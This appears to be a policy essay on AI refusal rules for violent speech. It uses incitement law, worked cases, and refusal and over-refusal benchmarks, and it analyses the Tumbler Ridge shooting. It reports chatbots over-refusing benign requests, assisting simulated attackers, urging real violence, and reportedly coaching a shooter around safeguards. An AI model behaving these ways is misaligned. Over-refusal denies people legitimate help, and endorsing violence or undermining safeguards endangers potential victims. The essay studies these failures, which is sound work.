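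O'Keefe and colleagues think democratically enacted laws give AI a more legitimate set of constraints than a company's own values. This is a good argument against an AI henchman, which would break the law for whoever it serves, but it is weaker for chatbots. The case for requiring AI to follow the law is strongest, in their view, where AI exercises government power, and they are unsure when to require it elsewhere. They don't ask for obedience to every law, and they would let an agent run some legal risk. That allowance matters a great deal for speech, because a model that refused whatever might conceivably be illegal would be useless to protesters.

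If a law-following model has no intent, it can't break incitement law, which requires intent, even by plainly calling for arson. A duty to obey that law therefore wouldn't restrict its output. The refusal rule would have to cover words that would be incitement or a threat *if a person had said and meant them*. That would block Rook's instruction, but it would still allow "Please die," the Texas remark, and a calm assurance to an angry man that he'd be morally right to shoot his boss.

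The main objection to the legal line is that judges drew it to restrain the state, which can imprison people. A company that declines to write something is more like a newspaper that rejects a letter. Barthold even considers a company's choice of what its model refuses to be part of the company's own expression. OpenAI made such a choice on October 30, 2026, when it announced that ChatGPT would give teenagers less information about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026). The changes also limit reconstructions of past mass attacks, and some limits apply at any age (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). A state that ordered the same changes would have to overcome the Supreme Court's decision on violent video games.

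The newspaper comparison is also flawed because a writer whose letter an editor rejects can still write, while some people now depend on a model for a decent paragraph in English. A few developers set the rules for an enormous number of these people. If those rules prohibit every angry leaflet, they mostly hurt people who can't write one themselves.

The incitement test also protects dissent less than its admirers suggest, because "lawless action" isn't limited to violence. A leaflet asking students to sit down at a segregated lunch counter tomorrow at noon calls for a specific offense, trespass, at a stated time and place, and the students may well come. The test could cover that leaflet on its face. A model should help write it, so a good refusal rule would permit more than the law does here.

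A developer can also forbid more than the law does while believing that it's only following the law. The first edition of the *Model Spec*, under a heading about complying with applicable laws, told the model not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity." The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* objected that this isn't the law in the United States. The objection is surely right about promoting, because *Brandenburg* protects promoting a crime in the abstract.

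The legal line, with the nonviolent offenses removed, is therefore a good default for public and political texts that a user will publish as his own. It is too permissive for what a model says in its own voice, where nobody's dissent is at stake, and for private messages to one person, because something that isn't quite a threat may still terrify the recipient.

### Six requests under one rule

A draft rule built on these distinctions could read as follows.

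1. In its own voice, or as a character discussing the user's real life, the model never urges, approves or promises unlawful violence against a real person.
2. The model doesn't write a text for a living audience that calls for a specific violent act and also gives a near time and place, an identified target, or signs that the audience is ready.
3. The model doesn't write a message that would make a reasonable recipient fear violence, given what the conversation reveals about her and the sender.
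4. The model may quote, explain or invent violent words that nobody living will receive as an instruction or a warning.
5. When it declines and someone may be in danger, the model also responds to the danger.

The second clause is stricter than *Brandenburg* because it requires refusal when a call to violence appears with any one of the other signals. The model has to respond before it's clear whether the rest will appear.

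Suppose a novelist asks a model to write the ransom note that a kidnapper leaves for a detective. The model should make it as frightening as the plot needs, since the detective doesn't exist. Then the user asks the model to replace the detective's name with that of a real woman in his town, put her street in the second line, and make the note short enough to text. The model should stop helping at that point. Although novels use real streets, this one doesn't need a private person's address in a ransom note, and the note doesn't need to fit in a text message. A more careful liar would have kept the fictional name and changed it himself, but the model would have given him little that he couldn't have copied from a published novel.

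A historical speech can set off every signal at once. Suppose a student asks for the speech John Brown might have given to his men the night in 1859 they set out to seize the federal armory at Harpers Ferry. A good one would urge armed men who were ready to go to commit a violent act at a named place within hours. But those men have been dead for over a century, so nobody will receive the speech as an instruction, and the model should write it. If the student then asks to change the armory to a police station in his own city and the date to next Saturday, the speech has a living audience, who would read it the same way even if he calls it an exercise in rhetoric.

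Suppose a protest organizer asks a model for chants for a march on police headquarters tomorrow. "No justice, no peace" is an easy case. "Burn it down" is harder because the march has a set time and place, there will be a crowd, and "burn" could be literal. But in political speech the phrase normally means getting rid of an institution, just as the young man in *Watts* wasn't planning to aim at President Johnson. The model should supply the chant unless the organizer has mentioned that some marchers are bringing gasoline, because the ordinary meaning is then no longer the likely one. A model that doesn't know about the gasoline will sometimes help with a chant that somebody takes literally. A broad reading of Anthropic's ban on promoting violence against property would prevent this, but the model would then refuse many peaceful organizers.

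A message to an ex-partner may be frightening even if it contains no violent words. Suppose a man tells the model that his former girlfriend has blocked him, that he has noticed she now parks behind the gym, and that he wants to let her know she can't just ignore him. A court might find that "I see you're parking behind the gym these days" isn't a true threat, but a reasonable woman in her position would still be afraid of what he might do. The model should therefore decline to write the message and explain that it would frighten her. It shouldn't offer a friendlier version either, because part of what frightens her is that he keeps finding ways to reach her. If they share a child and he needs to arrange Sunday's pickup, the model can write two plain sentences about that for him to send through whatever channel she has left open. The model should also help a woman tell such a man that she'll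 call the police if he comes back, since calling the police isn't violence.

A strict reading of the draft rule's second clause would let the model write a post telling people to come to the county courthouse at nine tonight with their rifles because "we're not letting those ballots leave the building." The post gives a time and place and calls for armed people, but it names no violent act. Carrying a rifle in public is legal in many states, and a defense lawyer would say the post announces a demonstration. Allowing it seems wrong, because people who bring guns to stop others from doing something are at least showing that they are willing to use them. The clause should also treat a call to gather armed in order to block or confront someone as a call to violence. It would still allow a flyer for a Saturday gun-rights rally where people will carry their rifles lawfully and listen to speeches.

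The last user wants approval, not a text to send to anyone. A drunk driver killed his brother and got eight months. The user writes that he has nothing left to live for and just needs someone to say he'd be right to take revenge on the man. Approval would be lawful if a person gave it, because saying that revenge is justified is abstract advocacy, but it could still do great harm. Under the first clause the model doesn't approve, and a deployer's instruction to always take the user's side, like Rook's, mustn't override that.

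Declining isn't enough for the brother, though. When a user says "I want to shoot someone," OpenAI's 2025 edition counted a bare refusal as a flaw and preferred an answer that acknowledges the anger and suggests talking to someone. The brother needs more than that. The model can agree that eight months sounds like very little for a life without endorsing his plan. It can also ask whether anyone is with him tonight, though his answer shouldn't affect whether it refuses. It should treat his remark about having nothing left to live for as a sign that he, as well as the driver, may be in danger.

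OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may revoke access when it detects someone apparently planning violence, and that it tries to calm users in distress and direct them to real-world help. This man could fall under either policy. If he has only asked for approval, closing his account would end a conversation in which the model might still persuade him to call someone. If he comes back with the driver's address and asks when the driver leaves for work, a human reviewer should look at the conversation quickly, and the model should tell him nothing about the driver.

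## Checking whether the refusal rule works

When a model gives a bad answer, either it broke the refusal rule or it followed a bad rule. More training fixes the first problem but entrenches the second, so a developer needs to know which problem it has. To find out, it can have people judge whether each answer was right without seeing the rule, and then check whether the answer obeyed the rule. If many answers obeyed the rule and were still wrong, the rule draws the line in the wrong place. The courthouse post about rifles and ballots is one such case, which the draft rule, read strictly, would have allowed.

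Matched pairs of requests locate the line more exactly. Each pair has two similar requests close to the line, one that the model should answer and one that it should refuse. The first might be a history student's request for a speech for John Brown's men, and the second a request for the same speech aimed at a police station next Saturday. In a test of 200 pairs, a model that refuses everything handles all 200 dangerous requests correctly, and its developer could advertise a perfect score. But it gets no pair right, because it also refuses every request it should answer. A model that refuses at random half the time gets about 50 pairs right.

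Researchers have mostly measured the two kinds of error separately, and often on subjects other than violence.

### Violent text that gets through

In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* says each "boy" showed that he was planning violence and then asked about places to target and weapons to use.

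Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100 percent of its responses and Meta AI in 97 percent. DeepSeek ended a conversation about long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of its responses.

Nearly all of this is assistance. The exception is Character.AI, which answered "Beat the crap out of him" when a tester asked how to make Senator Chuck Schumer "pay for his crimes." CTech calls this kind of reply untypical of other chatbots. The answer breaks the first clause of the draft rule, and a developer should count such answers separately because a model could improve greatly on requests about weapons and still tell an angry man to hit someone.

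The testers were also acting, and people in real trouble talk differently. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a Stanford-led study, covers 391,562 messages between chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, and 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from them. Another model flagged 133 messages as expressing users' violent thoughts about others. Two researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82.

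The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of those cases, but they discouraged self-harm in 56.4 percent of the 69 cases involving suicidal thoughts. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged violence, with 33.3 percent in a chart and 17 percent in the main text. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first and told him that if he still wanted to burn them afterward, he should "do it with her beside you."

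That sentence probably wouldn't count as incitement under *Brandenburg* because it specifies no time, but the draft rule forbids it because it urges a real man to kill real people. The nineteen people came forward because a chatbot had harmed them, so their cases can't show how often this happens to ordinary users, but they do show that the failure occurs without a tester trying to produce it.

### Lawful requests refused

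A company has to look for its mistaken refusals because, unlike a shooting, they don't lead to lawsuits or headlines. For example, a novelist might give up on a chapter because the model won't write the villain. The company can have people grade a random sample of refusals from real use, or write harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and check whether the model refuses them.

The results depend heavily on which requests the testers choose. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biology research, found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts in 91.7 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7 percent. In Anthropic's tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. These figures don't contradict each other, because the models and prompts differ, but neither measures how often Claude would refuse the novelist. The biology figures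 come from only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, and repeating a prompt reveals little about how a model would respond to other prompts.

A developer can also try to reduce both errors at once. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to dangerous requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic was right to report both results together. A test of the draft rule would need harmless requests about violence, such as a translation for a woman whose ex-husband has threatened her, or chants for a march.

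Some refusals do far more harm than depriving a user of a paragraph. *DistressBench* (2026) tested how models support people in crisis and found that Claude Fable 5 returned blank, filtered replies in up to 7.5 percent of 2,154 attempts. The figure is an upper bound because the testing software carried each blank into the rest of the conversation, where another blank usually followed. But 143 of the 176 runs of blanks began with the model's first reply, when there was no earlier blank to carry forward. For the man whose brother died, a blank reply would be worse than a clumsy one. An average over-refusal rate counts that blank the same as a refusal to write a limerick, so it doesn't show the difference in harm.

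### Judgment that weakens over a long conversation

Most of the alleged harm to Jonathan Gavalas came after weeks of conversation, and a test that sends one message and grades one reply would have missed it. *TAF-MED* (2026) shows the same problem in medicine, using 4,000 conversations with simulated users who said they meant to treat themselves. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4 percent of first replies, 63.0 percent of second replies and 53.1 percent of third replies. Of the 2,915 conversations that started safely, 61.4 percent later included unsafe guidance.

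The first reply also poorly predicted which model would stay safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8 percent compared with 33.8 percent). But 96.2 percent of its conversations that began safely later became unsafe, compared with 70.9 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. These results are for medical advice, and a model might be more or less consistent with violent requests. Still, a developer who tests only first replies to violent requests has no reason to assume that later replies are as safe.

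In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to the Gavalas case by replaying real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They gave each model a transcript up to one of the user's messages, let it write the next reply, and had GPT-5.1 grade that reply. To measure the effect of length, they added earlier messages from the same conversation to the start of the transcript. With 350 more messages, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence less often as the conversation grew longer.

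The extra messages contained an older chatbot's bad replies, which a model might have imitated. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of those replies from the effect of length, and estimated that each additional 100 messages still lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 percentage points. The sample is small, and the automatic grader's method matched human judgment only 78 percent of the time in an earlier check, but it is believable that the rate falls as conversations get longer.

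Newer models have improved, but unevenly. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2 percent of relevant cases in the main test, against 25.0 percent in the original conversations, and it almost never helped with harm. Qwen3.5-9B, also a recent model, discouraged harm in only 5.0 percent. Some models also refused when they should have acknowledged the user's feelings. Refusals made up 5.4 percent of all replies but 13.6 percent in the conversations chosen to test whether a model acknowledges the feelings behind thoughts of self-harm.

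Anyone testing the draft rule could borrow this design and make the same final request after 0, 20 and 350 earlier messages. If the answer changes though nothing relevant in the conversation has, the fault is in how consistently the model applies the rule, not in the rule itself. One bad reply should fail the whole conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) scores its 20-turn conversations that way. Averaging over 20 replies would give Rook 95 percent even if one reply was an instruction to hurt the neighbor, as long as the other nineteen were kind.

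### Whether anyone can apply a legal definition

Someone has to decide which answers were wrong in all these tests. Lawyers disagree a great deal about this, though they seem the obvious graders if the rule borrows from the law. The available studies concern European hate-speech laws, which differ from *Brandenburg* but raise a similar question about what a text is likely to cause.

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, gave 100 hateful tweets to a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law. Each decided whether the tweets could be prosecuted in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom, which took about ten hours. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.19 for Greek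 law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for British law.

Under British law, 41 tweets seemed prosecutable to at least one of the three, but only eight seemed so to all three. Under Greek law the numbers were 52 and four. They disagreed mainly about whether a tweet could incite violence, often because they had so little context. For "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall," two saw no clear racial motive, while the third considered the political climate and would have prosecuted. Experienced judges might agree more often, but the work of appeals courts suggests that they don't agree reliably either.

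Annotators agree more when the questions are narrower. For *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), annotators applied European Union rules to German posts. Korre and colleagues report that the annotators agreed fairly well on which group a post attacked and what kind of attack it was (kappas of 0.52 to 0.70), but less on whether the post was punishable (0.33 to 0.43). This is partly because German courts require that the writer intended to stir up hatred, so annotators had to guess at a state of mind from a few lines of text. If a model had written those lines, there might have been no state of mind to guess at.

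Models asked to apply such laws tend to confuse offensive speech with illegal speech. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), von Cossel tested six models on section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which covers inciting hatred or calling for violence against a protected group in a way suited to disturb the public peace. The main test used 868 posts that two lay annotators had agreed on. When the prompt only named the offense and asked for a yes or no, the models caught 89 to 100 percent of the punishable posts, but 63 to 72 percent of the posts they flagged were lawful. Giving them the full statute and definitions didn't reliably help. Most of the models flagged Holocaust denial, which a different subsection forbids.

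The results improved when von Cossel had the models answer a separate question about each element and combined the answers with a fixed formula. With the three best models, only 14 to 20 percent of flags were wrong, and the system caught 82 to 89 percent of the punishable posts. With GPT-5 mini, however, it caught only 14 percent. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method. The most precise model found eight of the nine punishable posts in a set of 102 labeled by an expert, and raised five false alarms. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), a paper on detecting criminal defamation, likewise describes current systems as only partly able to apply the thresholds in a statute.

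The draft rule's second clause suits this method because it requires a call to a specific violent act plus at least one of several other signals. A developer can ask a model about each element separately and combine the answers mechanically. When the result is wrong, the developer can tell from the separate answers which question failed. If human graders keep disagreeing about whether an audience is "ready," the problem is the rule's wording, which training can't fix.

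### One right flag in a hundred

In the expert's sample, about one post in 11 was punishable. Real traffic contains far less, and that makes even an excellent detector unreliable. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100 million conversations contain a real call to violence. A detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 real calls found

99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 innocent conversations flagged

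990 ÷ (990 + 100,000) ≈ 0.0098

Only about one flag in 100 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one innocent conversation in 100,000, a hundredth of its current rate.

Actual figures from social media are only slightly better. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets representing one full day on Twitter in 2022. About 0.29 percent were hateful and 0.025 percent, or one in 4,000, were violent hate speech. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many tweets that were not hateful. Most mistakes by the best specialized detectors involved crude tweets that targeted no protected group. Some involved tweets that quoted hateful words without endorsing them.

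How a developer should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the model refuses outright, about 100 innocent users lose an answer for every real call it stops, which is a poor trade. If it gives a partial answer or a warning instead, innocent users lose very little.

Human review takes more time. At three minutes each, the 101,000 flagged conversations would take about 5,050 hours, or a day's work for 630 people. Suppose the reviewers confirm 90 percent of the real calls and mistakenly confirm 1 percent of the innocent conversations.

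| | Real calls to violence | Innocent conversations | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 990 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| After human review | 891 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Tonneau and colleagues used a detector to rank tweets for human reviewers. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2 percent of the ranking. By rough arithmetic, one in 22 of those top-ranked tweets would be hateful, compared with one in 345 in the whole stream. They estimated that reducing users' exposure to English-language hate by 80 percent this way would cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's annual revenue. A chatbot company could copy the method, but its reviewers would be reading private conversations.

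A company needs a further test before it calls the police, because even a real call to violence is usually only talk. If one in 100 of the 891 confirmed cases involves someone who will act, the police would get about 1,900 reports and find about nine dangerous people among them. Officers would visit more than 200 homes for each dangerous person, sometimes with guns drawn. Many companies would naturally choose imminence as the further test.

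### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police identified the suspect as 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the year before. According to The Decoder, an automated system had flagged her descriptions of gun violence and passed them to staff. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

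OpenAI said it had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities." But according to its statement in Seek Your Sounds, it reported users to the police only if their activity showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others," and it judged that hers did not. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) confirms that the company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

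The imminence requirement seems to have been the obstacle. Fortune (2026) cites a report that her activity didn't meet the criteria for an imminent threat. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from the law firm that represents the Gavalas family, dates the company's knowledge to June, about eight months before the attack. On timing, OpenAI was therefore right that nothing was imminent, but that correct judgment did not protect anyone.

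*Brandenburg* requires imminence because the state would otherwise imprison people for talk that others still have time to answer. Reporting someone to the police does not imprison them, and the time before an attack is when a report can help. The imminence requirement is therefore much harder to justify for warnings than for punishment.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient," Fortune reports, and he had already called for a national reporting threshold. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company failed to warn the police and never delivered promised safety reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). That month the province's attorney general asked the federal government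 to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). In October, OpenAI announced limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons, but these concern the answers users get, not when the company calls the police.

ChatGPT's answers may have mattered as much as the missing call to the police. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot telling the shooter, "You can still be twisted," and "Just be clever about it." Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, writes that Follman's reporting also revealed that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards. Taken alone, the two quoted sentences name no crime, so they wouldn't be incitement. If "twisted" referred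 to hurting people, the draft rule's first clause forbids this kind of approval. A model that followed that clause would have withheld its encouragement without anyone having to call the police.

According to Edelson, OpenAI objects to a lower threshold because frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. That sounds like a weak objection when compared with eight deaths. A stronger one is that people who expect a chatbot to report them will stop telling it about their violent thoughts, and some of them will then tell nobody. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites clinical evidence that talking about such thoughts can help patients. A lower threshold would also send the police to many more people who were never going to act.

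These objections are much weaker once a dozen employees have read the conversation and some of them want to call the police. By then the company has already intruded on the user's privacy, and human reviewers have ruled out most of the false alarms. Banning the account was a poor compromise, because the company could no longer monitor it and hadn't told anyone who could help.

A better rule would keep "credible" as the condition for acting and use "imminent" to decide how to act. If the danger is credible and imminent, the company would call the police. If it is credible but not imminent, the company would have time to try something less frightening than a police visit. The Stanford-led team suggests having crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation. For a minor, the company might contact a parent, unless the parent is part of the danger. To find out whether that threshold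 is too low, OpenAI would have to publish how many accounts its staff seriously considered reporting each year, how many it reported, and what the police found.
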